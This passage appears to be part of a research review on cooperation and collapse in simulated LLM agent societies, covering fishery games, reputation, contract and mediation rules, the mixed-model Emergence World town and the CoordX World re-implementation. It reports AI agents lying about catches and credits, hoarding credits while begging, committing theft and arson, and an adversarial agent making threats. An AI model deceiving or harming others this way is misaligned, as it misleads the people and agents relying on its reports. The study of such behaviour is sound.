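Researchers next added institutions deliberately. In *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership*, Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) built elections into the GovSim fishery. In each cycle, four candidates publish plans for managing the lake, the other agents vote, and the candidate with the most votes becomes leader. Everyone then fishes privately. Only the leader sees the true catches, and the leader can lie about them in the report that opens the discussion. The stock grows by a random factor between one and three, so a careful group can still have a bad season.

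Each candidate has a persona that sets how much it cares about its own catch compared with everyone else's. Altruists put the group first even at their own expense, prosocial candidates favour the group, individualists favour themselves, and competitive candidates also want others to do badly. Faulkner and colleagues ran 640 simulations of up to six cycles, most with eight agents and some with twenty, on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Across all of them, groups with elections caught 55.4 per cent more than groups without leaders and survived 128.6 per cent longer. The figures for eight GPT-4o agents with instructions to be honest show what lies behind the averages:

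| Leadership | Total catch | Cycles survived (of 6) | Runs in which the lake lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 118 | 1.9 | 0% |
| Elected, average of all candidate line-ups | 179 | 4.5 | 63% |
| Elected, mostly group-minded candidates | 186 | 5.6 | 90% |
| Permanent competitive leader | 101 | 1.1 | 0% |
| Permanent individualist leader | 165 | 3.2 | 40% |
| Permanent altruist leader | 182 | 5.2 | 80% |
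| Permanent prosocial leader | 221 | 5.8 | 90% |

Groups with elections differ from leaderless groups in more than the vote. A leaderless group has eight neutral agents, while a group with elections has four neutral voters and four candidates with personas, some of whom fish very little. Part of the gain may come from including altruistic agents. An experiment could isolate the effect of the vote by keeping the same candidates and picking the leader at random.

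The runs with permanent leaders are better evidence for institutions, because only one agent in eight has a persona in them. The lake lasted in 90 per cent of runs with a prosocial leader and in none without a leader. The leader's own restraint can't explain much of this. Leaderless groups caught about 62 units a cycle, or just under eight per agent, so a leader who takes about five leaves only about three more units in the lake. The other seven agents must have fished differently too. Perhaps the leader's plan gave them all the same limit to aim at, as the number in the universalization prompt did.

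A permanent prosocial leader also did better than elections, but elections protected against a permanent bad one. Voters mostly chose altruistic or prosocial candidates, and competitive ones often got no votes at all. But losing candidates kept fishing, and even a good leader had no power to stop them. In GPT-4o groups that were allowed to deceive, with one prosocial candidate against three selfish ones, the lake lasted in only one run out of ten. The three selfish candidates together took about 53 units a cycle, and a full lake can replace only 50 in an average season.

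Faulkner and colleagues also cite a contrary result from Slumbers and colleagues, who found that less altruistic leaders were generally better for survival in a simulated Mars colony, possibly because they pressed others to contribute to the common system. The kind of leader a group needs may depend on whether its members must show restraint or contribute more.

### Reputation

A group can also organise itself without leaders if its members remember how others behaved. Ren, Fu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs*, using twenty agents running on GPT-4o mini, some with prosocial and some with selfish preferences. After each meeting, an agent writes a short judgement of its partner and one of itself, each with a score from −1 to 1. It can pass on gossip, and it decides whether to keep the partner or cut the connection. No central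 authority judges or punishes the agents.

The agents played a prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs used above, decided whether to join an energy-saving programme, and made investments that the receiver could refuse to share as agreed. They cooperated 93, 85 and 98 per cent of the time respectively with the full system, and 9, 19 and 17 per cent without it. Cooperative agents formed dense clusters and isolated the defectors.

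Ren and colleagues also removed gossip and written reputations one at a time. Without gossip, cooperation fell by only two to four percentage points. Without written reputations, cooperation fell to 46, 29 and 26 per cent, with wide differences between runs. Gossip may have mattered so little because it gave agents little warning about one another. In the energy-saving setting, about 90 per cent of it was positive.

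### Four rules compared

Each of these experiments compared a single institution with having none. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared several institutions under the same conditions. They used newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, and told every agent to maximise its own points. The agents played four games in which selfish play leaves everyone worse off: the prisoner's dilemma, a public goods game, a trust game and the traveler's dilemma, in which each player gains by slightly undercutting the other's price.

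The agents played the games in their original form and under four kinds of added rule. Under repetition, the same players met again with a probability of 0.8 after each round. Under reputation, partners changed every round, but each player could see a partner's recent record. Under mediation, players could let a program move for them, and they knew its strategy in advance. It might, for example, cooperate only if every player had handed over their move. Under contracts, players could agree on payments that depended on what each of them did.

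Contracts can remove the incentive to defect. In the *CoopEval* version of the prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators earn 2 points each and two defectors earn 1 each. If only one player defects, the defector earns 3 and the cooperator earns 0. Suppose both players sign a contract under which anyone who defects on a cooperator pays the cooperator 2 points. A lone defector now ends up with 1 and the cooperator with 2. Each player therefore earns 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, whatever the other does.

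In the results, 0 per cent means the payoff from everyone defecting and 100 per cent the payoff from everyone cooperating:

| Added rule | Average payoff | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Reputation, including the records of partners' partners | 23% | – |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 32% | – |
| Repetition | 59% | 99% |
| Mediation | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts | 80% | 100% |

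The last column comes from a calculation in which models that earn more than average become more common over a thousand steps, as if users kept switching to whatever performed best. This selection drives out the more cooperative models when there are no added rules, but removes the ones that fail to cooperate when there is repetition, mediation or contracts. In a market where users choose their agents, rules can therefore help determine which models make up the population, so the two explanations partly overlap.

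Tewolde and colleagues proved that each of these rules can support full cooperation among selfish players, though repetition and reputation do so only if the game is likely enough to continue. In practice, payoffs ranged from 23 to 80 per cent. The repeated-game condition was easily met, since the threshold for their prisoner's dilemma is again 0.5. They also tried continuation probabilities of 0.7 and 0.9 and saw no effect on repetition. But every value they tried was above the threshold, so the experiment doesn't show whether agents would stop cooperating below it.

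Reputation did poorly in *CoopEval*, yet Ren and colleagues' agents cooperated in more than nine rounds out of ten. The most likely reason for the difference is that Ren's agents could drop bad partners, while the *CoopEval* agents had to play whomever they drew. The *CoopEval* agents also had purely selfish instructions and used the records badly, cooperating less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record at all. Because they mostly didn't reward a good reputation, agents had little reason to earn one.

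The underlying model still mattered under every rule. With contracts, the non-reasoning version of Gemini 3 Flash earned 114 per cent of the cooperative payoff, which is possible only at the expense of others, while GPT-4o earned 45 per cent and Claude 56 per cent. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes too generous under contracts. But all six models earned far more with contracts than without. This supports institutions more strongly than the fishery does, because these agents generally understood that defecting earned more in a single round, and giving them a number would not have changed that.

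### Who builds the institutions?

One objection is that researchers designed the elections, the reputation records and the systems that make contracts binding. Ostrom's villagers made their own rules, so these experiments may show only that agents behave well when someone else has done the hard work of making the rules.

The objection counts against the stronger claim that agent populations will preserve themselves. It does not affect the weaker version of the institutional view, in which an operator chooses the agents' rules, because the operator only needs to know that the rules work.

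The evidence is mixed on whether agents can create their own institutions. The *CoopEval* agents had to write their own contracts and mediators and then vote on them. In most games, at least one proposal won every participant's approval 70 to 90 per cent of the time. In the public goods game, 94 per cent of the proposed contracts made cooperating the best choice whatever the others did. In the trust game, most models achieved this only 50 to 67 per cent of the time. The group needed only one good proposal, so a few capable drafters could make up for the others. Agents can therefore work out the details of an institution when they are given its form, a way to vote and guaranteed enforcement. GovSim's fishers had none of these and could only talk to one another. Most groups failed, though largely with models that now look weak. Claude's town in Emergence World and Rehm's fishers passed their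 own laws, but within frameworks the researchers had built.

Agents on the open internet have no such framework, and some researchers want to design one. *Democracy-in-Silico* (2025) presents institutional design as a form of alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. *Governance by Design* (Ruan, 2026) offers a detailed plan, with sixteen institutions for agents that find and deal with one another without a central operator. The plan follows the sociologist Talcott Parsons, who argued that every lasting society must secure resources, pursue common goals, hold its members together and pass on its values. It assigns four institutions to each of these functions, from production and law-making to courts and education. Ruan considered Ostrom's approach but set it aside because it focuses on particular arrangements of rules and offers no complete checklist.

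Ruan then compared the plan with OpenClaw, an open system of independently run agents whose social network, Moltbook, had more than 770,000 registered accounts, about 12 per cent of them active. At most 19 per cent of the 64 institutional functions existed in any form. Developers had built payment systems and registries but hardly any ways to make or enforce common rules, and nothing connected the parts. Ruan found the same pattern in other tools built for agents, and sees a leak of 1.5 million agent access keys and the spread of 1,184 malicious add-ons as symptoms.

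This suggests that governance doesn't appear by itself in the first few months after agents start trading. It is weaker evidence that missing institutions cause collapse. The 64 functions come from a theory of human society, one author used public documents to judge which were present, and nobody has built the sixteen institutions to see whether agents fare better with them. Ruan also concedes that some agents will treat rules as obstacles to get around, and therefore wants enforcement that would work even if they never accept the rules.

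## The case that the surrounding population decides

Some researchers think a model tested alone, or in a group of its own copies, can behave quite differently among other agents. An agent that never steals among honest neighbours might steal among thieves, and a violent one might calm down when nobody hits back. If these researchers are right, nobody can predict whether a society will persist or collapse by testing its members one at a time, which is how developers usually test models before release.

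Neighbours could have this effect in two ways. They can attack an agent, which gives it a reason to retaliate that it would otherwise lack. They can also change what an agent treats as normal, so that it starts robbing residents who have done it no harm. Akkil and colleagues use the term "normative drift" for cases where an agent's conduct shifts towards the norms of the agents around it. Their main evidence is the fifth town of Emergence World, which mixed all four models.

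### The mixed town

The mixed town had the same ten residents, laws and starting money as the uniform towns. Claude ran the risk researcher Kade and the community anchor Lovely. GPT-5-mini ran the explorer Horizon and the innovation leader Spark. Grok ran the scientist Genome, the engineer Anvil and the intelligence specialist Blackbox. Gemini ran the conflict mediator Anchor, the resource strategist Flora and the behaviour analyst Mira.

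After fifteen days, three of the ten agents were alive. The town had the most votes and public posts of the five, but its agents approved proposals at a rate close to what Akkil and colleagues consider gridlock. Late in the run, the survivors tried to replace the dead by passing a proposal to create an agent called Lux, and Kade and Lovely published a letter welcoming it. The town hall marked the proposal as carried out, but Lux never appeared.

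Two agents, Flora and Mira, committed 216 of the town's 237 violations:

| Model | Agents in the mixed town | Violations there | Share of actions, mixed town | Share of actions, uniform town |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | Flora (114), Mira (102), Anchor (3) | 219 | 4.2% | 5.3% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | Blackbox (9), Anvil (1), Genome (0) | 10 | 0.4% | 4.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | Horizon (4), Spark (1) | 5 | 0.5% | 0.4% |
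| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Kade (3), Lovely (0) | 3 | 0.04% | 0% |

These counts are uncertain because the sources are inconsistent. In their post for the company, Akkil and colleagues report 352 crimes in the mixed town without explaining why the figure differs. The paper also attributes 28 arsons to Flora in one passage and 56 in another.

The figures allow a rough test of whether the members' separate records would have predicted the town's fate. If every agent had offended as often as the average resident of its model's own town, the three Gemini-run agents would have committed about 205 crimes, the three Grok-run agents about 55, and the other four almost none. The total of 260 is close to the 237 that the paper counts, although the estimate for Grok is far off. The method predicts survival less well. Gemini's and Claude's towns lost nobody, so all five agents running on those models would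 be expected to live. Only three agents in the town survived, and Kade and Lovely were both still writing when three were left, so at least two of the three Gemini-run agents must have died.

Mira, one of the dead, cast the deciding vote for its own removal after the town's government and Mira's relationships broke down. In its diary, Mira called the act "the only remaining act of agency that preserves coherence". The entry is weak evidence of why Mira voted that way, because it was written by a language model whose prompt asks it to journal its experiences. The population also decided the removal, since Mira's vote could be decisive only if enough other residents had already voted the same way.

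### Did Claude's agents pick up bad habits?

The company's post put the contamination of peaceful agents first among its findings. It reported that Claude-run agents had taken up intimidation and theft in mixed populations, and suggested, based on a single episode, that a safe agent can learn unsafe norms from its peers.

Flora started burning buildings on the fourth day. By the tenth, it had burned Kade's home twice and the public library twice. Since agents can recharge only at home, these attacks may have put Kade's survival at risk. Kade sent Flora a message saying "You burned my home twice", which the software logged as intimidation, and then stole from Flora twice. The message and the two thefts were the only violations by any Claude-run agent in the mixed town, out of 8,168 actions. Lovely lived through the same fires and committed no violations in about 4,000 actions.

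This looks more like retaliation than drift. Kade stole twice, both times from the agent that had attacked it, then stopped, and it never punched anyone or set a fire. An agent that had adopted its neighbours' norms would probably have robbed others too and kept stealing.

Kade's clean record in Claude's town also doesn't show that its character changed. Kade had one such outburst in 4,122 actions in the mixed town. At the same rate, it would have had about a 64 per cent chance of no outbursts in its 1,826 actions in Claude's town. Luck is a less convincing explanation for the clean record of all ten residents there. But none of them ever had its house burned down, so the record doesn't show how they would have reacted.

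By another measure, the Claude-run agents behaved better in the mixed town. Claude's own town had 18 confirmed lies about credits. The mixed town had twelve confirmed lies, of which ten came from Gemini-run agents and none from Claude-run ones. The Claude-run agents also kept up the constructive habits of their own town. On the twelfth day, for example, Lovely published a statistical study of the residents' aggression that cited earlier work by Kade, and built a brick monument to the dead.

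The largest change was the opposite of what the headline suggests. The Grok-run agents committed ten violations in 2,277 actions in the mixed town, compared with the roughly 105 they would have committed at the rate of their own town. If neighbours caused these changes, the mixed town mainly shows that calmer neighbours can restrain a violent model, since it worsened Claude's conduct far less than it improved Grok's.

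### What one mixed town can't show

Akkil and colleagues attribute Grok's improvement to the low-violation majority around it. In the same paper, they praise the Claude-run pair for continuing their research amid a high-violation majority. Both descriptions are defensible because most residents rarely committed violations while two did so constantly. But if the same neighbours can count as a good or a bad influence depending on the result, the theory fits any outcome.

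Part of the drop in Grok's figure, from 4.6 per cent in its own town to 0.4 per cent in the mixed town, may also come from Grok having calmer roles there. The first figure is an average over ten roles and the second an average over three. In Grok's own town, the first day's violence began with Blackbox, Anchor and Flora, whose role profiles include instructions to seek leverage, stir up conflict and reshape who gets credits. In the mixed town, Grok ran only Blackbox of these three, and Gemini ran the other two. Comparing only Blackbox, Anvil and Genome, the roles Grok played in both towns, would remove this problem, and the logs for that are public.

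Chance is harder to rule out. Gemini's three agents had violation rates of 7.8, 3.1 and 0.6 per cent in the same town under the same laws. That spread is much wider than the difference between Gemini's two averages, 5.3 and 4.2, so the neighbours' apparent restraining effect on Gemini could easily be noise. The thousands of actions behind each percentage don't help much because they aren't independent, since a single feud can produce fifty punches. Each town is only one observation of how mixed company changes a model. Akkil and colleagues would need many mixed towns, with the models swapping roles from run to run, to separate peer influence from luck and roles.

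### Majorities, defectors and managers

Small games are easy to repeat, and researchers can change an agent's neighbours while keeping everything else fixed. In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026) had groups of five agents play a public goods game for twenty rounds. In each round, an agent receives 20 tokens and decides how many to put into a common pool. The pool grows by a factor of 1.6, and the five share it equally. An agent gets back only 0.32 tokens for each one it contributes, so it earns the most by keeping everything. But if all five contribute everything, each ends up with 32 tokens.

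Alibaba's Qwen Plus never contributed when it was grouped with copies of itself and had no way to communicate. When it joined four agents running on other models, it contributed in every round and gave 19 of its 20 tokens on average. Seyedin and colleagues describe this as the majority's norm overriding the individual's personality.

The jump from 0 to 100 per cent overstates the influence of peers, because the mixed groups could also talk and had an elected manager who could punish. Communication alone raised all-Qwen groups to 62 per cent. With communication and a manager, they reached between 56 and 76 per cent, depending on how the manager got the job. When a permanent manager running on another model supervised four Qwen workers, the workers cooperated 91 to 95 per cent of the time, although all their peers were also Qwen. Cooperative peers seem to have helped, but much of the improvement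 occurred without them.

Seyedin and colleagues then removed the manager from the mixed groups. Cooperation held in the one mixture without Qwen and fell by 9 to 19.5 percentage points in the others. When Qwen was grouped with Grok 3, the other habitual free-rider, both drifted towards giving nothing by the final round. But in a group of four Claude agents and one Qwen agent, cooperation stayed at 99.5 per cent. This suggests that a cooperative majority can keep one defector cooperating, but not two. The study ran five trials per condition, did not report how much they varied, and counted even a one-token contribution as cooperation.

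An uncooperative agent does more damage when the group shares a resource. Kulshreshtha, Du and colleagues (2025), in *The Subtle Art of Defection*, put one uncooperative agent into groups of four in GovSim. Without that agent, groups running on GPT-5-mini or GPT-4.1-mini preserved the resource for all twelve months. With it, the resource lasted an average of six months in the GPT-5-mini groups and about five in the GPT-4.1-mini groups. The uncooperative agent followed a plan that another model wrote in advance and adjusted after each turn. It might act greedily, make threats, lie about its intentions or panic-buy.

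These collapses don't show that bad conduct spread, because a population can also collapse when its honest members keep to their old norm. In the cooperative GPT groups, each agent took 10 tons a month. Under one greedy plan, a single agent would take 25 tons a month. If the other three had still taken 10 each, the group would have taken 55 tons a month and emptied the lake at the fourth harvest. To offset the greedy agent's extra catch and save the lake, the other three would have had to cut their own catches to about 8 tons each from the start.

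The profit-maximising newcomer in the original GovSim study, by contrast, did cut its catch, probably because its instructions were different. Piatti and colleagues gave it a selfish goal but left it free to respond to the group, while the prompt for the threatening agent in the later study ruled out negotiation. Neighbours have much less influence over an agent whose operator has told it to ignore them than over one that is free to respond.

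Agents also need time to influence each other, and an overfished lake may collapse first. When Curvo and colleagues mixed strong and weak models in the fishery, in ratios of four to one and three to two, the weak GPT-4o-mini agents fished more sustainably than they did among themselves. The stronger agents sometimes took less than their share to compensate for the weak ones. But in some runs, the weak agents overfished so heavily in the first month that the lake collapsed before the stronger agents could influence them.

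### Who persuades whom

If agents influence one another, it matters which ones yield. In *Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models*, Laustsen, Petersen and colleagues (2026) measured influence between pairs of models. The two models separately judged a text, for example whether a remark was sarcastic. When they disagreed, one saw the other's answer and explanation and judged again. The influence score is how much this changed its probability of giving the other model's answer, from 0 for no effect to 1 for a complete reversal. Most pairs scored above 0.5.

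Models differed about twice as much in how easily they gave way as in how well they persuaded. A model that was consistent on its own could still be swayed by others. Google's Gemma 27B gave the same verdict in all ten repetitions for 99.95 per cent of the sarcasm samples, yet it had an influence score of 0.89 when another model disagreed. The effect of mixing models also varied. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b gave way less to other models than to copies of itself, while Llama 70B gave way more. A developer who tested either model only among its own copies would have misjudged how it behaves in a mixed group.

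Changing a verdict on a sentence is very different from changing one's mind about theft, and the study used small, open models that had a single exchange. Its results support the general claim that the surrounding population influences an agent, but not any particular account of what happened to Grok or Claude.

### Preferences that only the group has

The strongest evidence against predicting a population's fate from its individual members comes from a game in which no agent can gain at another's expense. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, repeatedly paired 24 agents at random and had each choose a letter from a list of ten. An agent gained 100 points if its partner chose the same letter and lost 50 if not. Each agent remembered its last five rounds and wasn't told that it belonged to a population. With three of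 the four models tested, the whole group had settled on one letter by about the fifteenth round. Groups of 200 did the same.

Any letter would have worked equally well, but some won far more often than others. To find out why, Ashery and colleagues reduced the choice to two letters, Q and M. Agents with an empty memory chose each about half the time, so they had no measurable preference. The bias appeared after they had met other agents. When a Llama 3.1 agent has failed to match twice, playing M and then Q, and its latest partner chose M, it switches to M 85 per cent of the time. When it has played Q and then M, and its latest partner chose Q, it switches to Q only 45 per cent of the time. By the third round, agents chose M 56 per cent of the time overall, and every further match on M reinforced the lead. Testing single agents without any history would therefore miss the population's consistent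 bias.

Ashery and colleagues also tested how easily a few agents could overturn a convention. They let a population agree on one letter, then added committed agents that always played the other. The share of committed agents needed to convert everyone depended on the model and on which letter was already in place, ranging from 67 per cent with Llama 2 to 2 per cent (one agent in 48) with Llama 3. In similar experiments with people, the threshold was about 25 per cent. With Llama 3.1, a population that started on the weaker letter abandoned it without any committed agents.

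Each of these populations ran on a single model. *Who Is the Influencer?* (2026) describes the same kind of game with mixed populations from seven model families, in which the stronger model's convention took over. The paper proposes that language models repeat whatever is most common in their memory, and that larger models do this more firmly, so they hold their position while smaller ones move. In the paired judgements of Laustsen and colleagues, however, small models often persuaded as well as large ones. Holding a position over many rounds may be a different advantage from persuading another model once. In either case, a model's influence can exceed its share of the population, so population shares are a poor guide to which model's norms will prevail.

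An agent gives up part of its catch when it follows a norm of restraint but loses nothing by adopting a letter, so it is uncertain whether so few agents could tip a population into or out of overfishing.

### Learning from neighbours

Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, studied costly norms in a shared fishery. Their agents didn't know how the stock grew or how their actions affected their earnings, and had to learn this from experience. They could see how some others were doing, punish one another at their own expense, and vote each round on a group norm. A run ended when the stock collapsed, when the first agent starved, or after fifty rounds.

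The researchers then removed the two channels, imitation and voting, through which agents affected one another's norms. Groups with neither channel lasted 16.2 rounds on average, groups that could only imitate successful neighbours lasted 17.6, and groups that could only vote on a norm lasted 27.1. Imitation alone barely helped because the most successful fisher in the short term is often the one who overfishes. Among agents that began with selfish maxims, groups that voted without imitating lasted 38.2 rounds, longer than those with both channels. Imitating neighbours can thus do an agent more harm than good unless the group also has a way to agree on what to do, which is partly an argument for institutions.

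Gupta and colleagues also varied the population's starting maxims, which were altruistic, selfish or a mixture. In a lake where fish reproduced quickly, the starting mixture accounted for about 2 per cent of the variation in survival, and the underlying model for 28 per cent. In a poorer lake, neither explained much alone, though larger models tended to last longer when they started with altruistic maxims. This is evidence against the idea that a population's initial attitudes determine whether it survives. It is weaker evidence about populations that mix models, because every group ran on one model.

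An older experiment found that early neighbours could matter a great deal. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) had twelve agents play a donor game, in which one agent gives away part of its resources and the recipient gets twice that amount. Partners never met again, but donors could see how recipients had treated others. After twelve rounds, the richer half survived, and six new agents read the survivors' strategies before writing their own. Over ten such generations, groups running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet learned to cooperate and to withhold gifts from free-riders, while GPT-4o groups grew more distrustful.

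The model clearly mattered, but so did the starting population. Different runs of the same model ended differently, which Vallinder and Hughes attribute partly to the strategies that the first generation happened to write. Later agents inherited a culture from earlier ones, so a generous or suspicious start could persist long after the first agents were gone.

However, selection may not have driven the changes. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) points out that a model may tend to make a strategy more generous or more suspicious with each rewrite, regardless of which agents survive. Running the same generations without selection would test this. If cooperation rises just as much, the cause is the model's rewriting habits, and the success of cooperative neighbours had little to do with it.

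## Whether populations die of violence or of neglected upkeep

Grok's town in Emergence World recorded 183 crimes and was empty after about four days, and much of the press blamed the crimes. Kotaku described the town as "chaos, murder, arson and total extinction". Euronews (2026) reported that some agents descended into theft, intimidation, death and the collapse of their whole society. Felton, in *Elon Musk's Grok Ran A Simulated World*, described agents that quickly turned violent and a society that collapsed soon afterwards. Akkil and colleagues encouraged this reading in Emergence AI's own post, where they wrote that the town showed instability "leading to early collapse".

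But agents in Emergence World can't kill each other by assault, because an agent dies only if its energy runs out or the town votes to delete it. Votes probably killed few of Grok's agents, since that town had only ten proposals of any kind, according to Gizmodo's *Researchers Put AI Models in Charge of a Simulated Society*. Hyland-Wood and colleagues, who studied the original tool-call logs, concluded that the deaths appear to have come from lack of energy rather than crime.

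That conclusion is less decisive than it sounds. When the rules allow only two ways to die, nearly every death will count as an energy death, much as nearly every human death involves the heart stopping. The dispute is over whether the agents ran out of energy because they neglected to earn credits and recharge, or because the disorder around them stopped them from doing so.

### The case that upkeep decides

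On the first view, a population lasts as long as its members keep earning what they need and using it, and crime matters much less. Survival did not track crime in the four single-model towns. Claude's was peaceful and survived, Gemini's survived 683 crimes, Grok's was violent and died, and GPT-5-mini's died after only two crimes. Reporters accepted that GPT-5-mini's town died of neglect, and Angelo wrote that its agents forgot to prioritise their own survival. Few asked whether Grok's agents had also neglected theirs.

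The dates suggest they might have. Akkil and colleagues' daily counts of suspicious actions begin on 29 March for every town. They end on 3 April for Grok's violent town and on 4 April for GPT-5-mini's quiet one, only a day apart.

A rough calculation gives a similar date. Hyland-Wood and colleagues made energy fall five times faster in CoordX World, their copy of the town, than in the original. A full charge there lasts six hours, which implies about thirty hours in the original. If one credit buys a full recharge, as the agents' pleas for a single credit suggest, an agent with no income would live for thirty hours on its starting energy and another thirty on each of its three starting credits, or five days in all. A town that awards no grants would therefore die out in under a week, even without violence.

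The extinct towns also produced few blog posts or other work that could have earned them grants. Claude's agents published about 17 blog and billboard posts a day and Gemini's about 19, while Grok's published between four and five and GPT-5-mini's about two. Posts are only a proxy for income, and a shrinking population writes less. Still, Gemini's town had the most crime of the four and was also the most productive, so crime evidently didn't stop its agents from working.

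### How CoordX World was built

Hyland-Wood and colleagues needed a town they could rerun to compare enforced and unenforced rules. They asked Emergence AI for its engine on 30 October 2026 but had received no answer when they finished their paper a month later, so their study uses a town they rebuilt from the material Emergence AI had released.

They copied the prompts, the ten role profiles and the constitution almost word for word. Where the original paper described a rule without a number, they chose one and listed it as an assumption. Where it gave no rule, they looked in the logs. For example, the paper mentions twenty types of relationship but names only four, so they took fourteen from the logs and two from the documentation.

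They had to change other parts. To save money, they cut the number of tools from more than 120 to 39 and the run length from fifteen days to two or three. Grok 4.1 Fast was no longer available, so they used the later Grok 4.20, also in a non-reasoning version. They chose Grok because its town had produced the worst result, so a method that controlled its agents would be more impressive than one that controlled well-behaved agents.

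Finally, they ran pilots and adjusted the world until its agents behaved like those in the original Grok town. Because they tuned for this resemblance, it can't confirm that they guessed the original rules correctly. They call the result a re-implementation, not a replication, and limit their conclusions to comparisons inside CoordX World.

They also have a commercial interest in the results. All three list CoordX as their affiliation, and the study tests CoordX technology. Two designed its protocol, which keeps signed records shared by several parties, and all three designed the type system, which checks each action against a rule and can refuse it. To limit the effect of this interest, they fixed their hypotheses, conditions and run lengths before the first main run of each study. They later published these plans with the code, the logs and every run, including the pilots.

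A company that sells a way to block forbidden acts benefits if people believe that such acts destroy societies. The findings about energy go against that interest, which makes them more credible. Even so, the paper's introduction repeats the popular account that the original Grok society "collapsed into violence", although its own analysis of the logs attributes the collapse to energy.

From those logs, Hyland-Wood and colleagues also concluded that crime brought the offender nothing of value. A punch raised an agent's Influence, but Influence had no effect on anything. If they are right, the Live Science headline was wrong that the agents committed crimes to survive. The conclusion is easier to accept for punches than for thefts, because a stolen credit can pay for a recharge and is worthless only to an agent that doesn't recharge.

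### What happened when they ran it

In the first two pilots, every agent died from lack of energy. Hyland-Wood and colleagues then added paid shifts at seven workplaces so that crime rather than starvation would decide the outcome.

Their first study ran this revised town 21 times, for three game days each, under seven settings. One setting did not enforce the ban on crime. In another, the software signed and recorded every action but still allowed it. A third blocked every crime. The other four blocked each type of crime only after it reached a limit, based on how often Australians are victims of it. The lowest limit matched the Australian rate, and the others were 10, 30 and 100 times higher.

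| Rule on crime | Worlds that collapsed (of 3) | Survivors of 10, average (range) | Crimes per world, average (range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No enforcement | 2 | 4.0 (2–7) | 12.3 (0–33) |
| Signed record, no enforcement | 1 | 4.0 (2–5) | 8.7 (3–20) |
| Every crime refused | 1 | 5.0 (3–7) | 0 |
| Limit at the Australian rate | 1 | 5.0 (4–6) | 1.3 (1–2) |
| Limit 10 times higher | 0 | 5.7 (5–7) | 7.0 (6–9) |
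| Limit 30 times higher | 1 | 5.0 (4–6) | 12.3 (0–31) |
| Limit 100 times higher | 2 | 4.0 (3–5) | 5.3 (1–13) |

Starvation continued to determine the outcome. Across all seven settings, 112 of the 210 agents died. One of the three worlds where crime was impossible still collapsed to three agents, and its deaths came from lack of energy. Blocking every crime saved an average of one agent per world compared with no enforcement, which is small relative to the differences between runs under the same rule.

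The three worlds without enforcement fit even less well with the idea that crime kills populations. The one with 33 crimes kept seven agents, the most of the three. The other two collapsed, one with four crimes and the other with none. Hyland-Wood and colleagues had predicted that a world without crime would be stable, meaning that it would not collapse, would stay within its crime limit and would still be passing votes on the last day. They concluded that their test of stability had measured the economy more than crime.

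Paid work had removed poverty as a cause of starvation, but agents still died holding credits because they kept working and stopped recharging. Shifts use up energy, and these agents did not spend their earnings to restore it. Hyland-Wood and colleagues found the same pattern in the original logs. Fishers who take too little can also starve beside a full lake, though an agent with unspent credits has already earned money it could use to stay alive.

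Neglect is simpler to remedy than poverty. For their second study, Hyland-Wood and colleagues added low-energy warnings and an automatic recharge for any agent that reached zero energy with a credit to spend. None of that study's five crime-free worlds collapsed. In their fourth study, no agents died in the five worlds where a dishonest host let 71 crimes through, while seven died in worlds without crime.

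CoordX World probably exaggerates the danger of starvation. Its agents get one turn an hour, so a full charge lasts six turns, although an agent can call several tools in a turn. In the original Claude town, Kade took 1,826 actions in fifteen days, or about 150 every thirty hours. An agent with that many chances to recharge is less likely to miss them all. The high death rate in CoordX World may therefore come partly from the faster clock, and it is weak evidence of how often agents would starve in the original.

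CoordX World is also poor evidence of what theft and arson can do, because nearly all the offences in the first study were intimidation, which takes no credits and closes no buildings. The study shows that a population can die without crime, but not whether the crimes in the original Grok town helped to starve its residents.

### How disorder could still starve a town

People who blame violence can argue that disorder caused all the energy deaths. An agent in a feud has less time to earn and recharge. A thief can take the credits an agent needs, and an arsonist can shut it out of its home, the only place where it can recharge.

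The claim that crime left agents too little time to recharge is the weakest part of this reply. Crimes made up 4.6 per cent of actions in Grok's town. Its agents took about 3,800 other actions before they died, and going home to recharge takes only a couple. Wasted turns also can't explain why the crime-free world collapsed. The software refused 87 attempted crimes across the three strict worlds, but a single agent, Anchor, made 73 of them. The other agents made only 14 attempts in total, and most of those agents in the collapsed world died anyway. A feud might still do harm by filling an agent's prompts with threats and grievances until it overlooks the warning about energy. A count of actions can't detect that failure of attention.

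Theft is a more plausible cause. One theft can take up to ten credits, and an agent that loses its three starting credits loses about ninety hours of life by the estimate above. The town as a whole loses only if the stolen credits end up with an agent that never spends them on energy. In Grok's town, Mira kept announcing that its energy was at zero and begging for one credit while it held about fifteen, half as many as the whole town had started with. Akkil and colleagues classed the pleas as deception about money. They also note that Mira never recharged, so if its energy really was at zero, it was starving with enough money for about fifteen recharges. Mira fits both explanations, because it neglected its own upkeep and may have kept credits from neighbours who would have used them.

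Arson closes a building for only four hours. The mixed town had 55 arsons in fifteen days, by the paper's per-agent count. If the fires had been spread evenly over its forty or so places, each place would have been closed about 1.5 per cent of the time. An agent whose charge lasts thirty hours can wait out one fire unless it has left recharging very late. Repeated attacks on one home would be more dangerous, but Kade, whose home burned twice, survived.

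Disorder could do the most damage by reducing grants, because an agent's income depends on its neighbours' votes. Residents who hate one another may stop rewarding good work, and then the town runs out of money. Gemini's town shows that this doesn't have to happen. On the same assumptions about energy, ten agents need about 110 recharges to last fifteen days, and the town began with thirty credits. Its residents must have obtained about eighty more, mostly by voting one another grants, while committing 683 crimes. Grok's agents may have reacted to violence differently.

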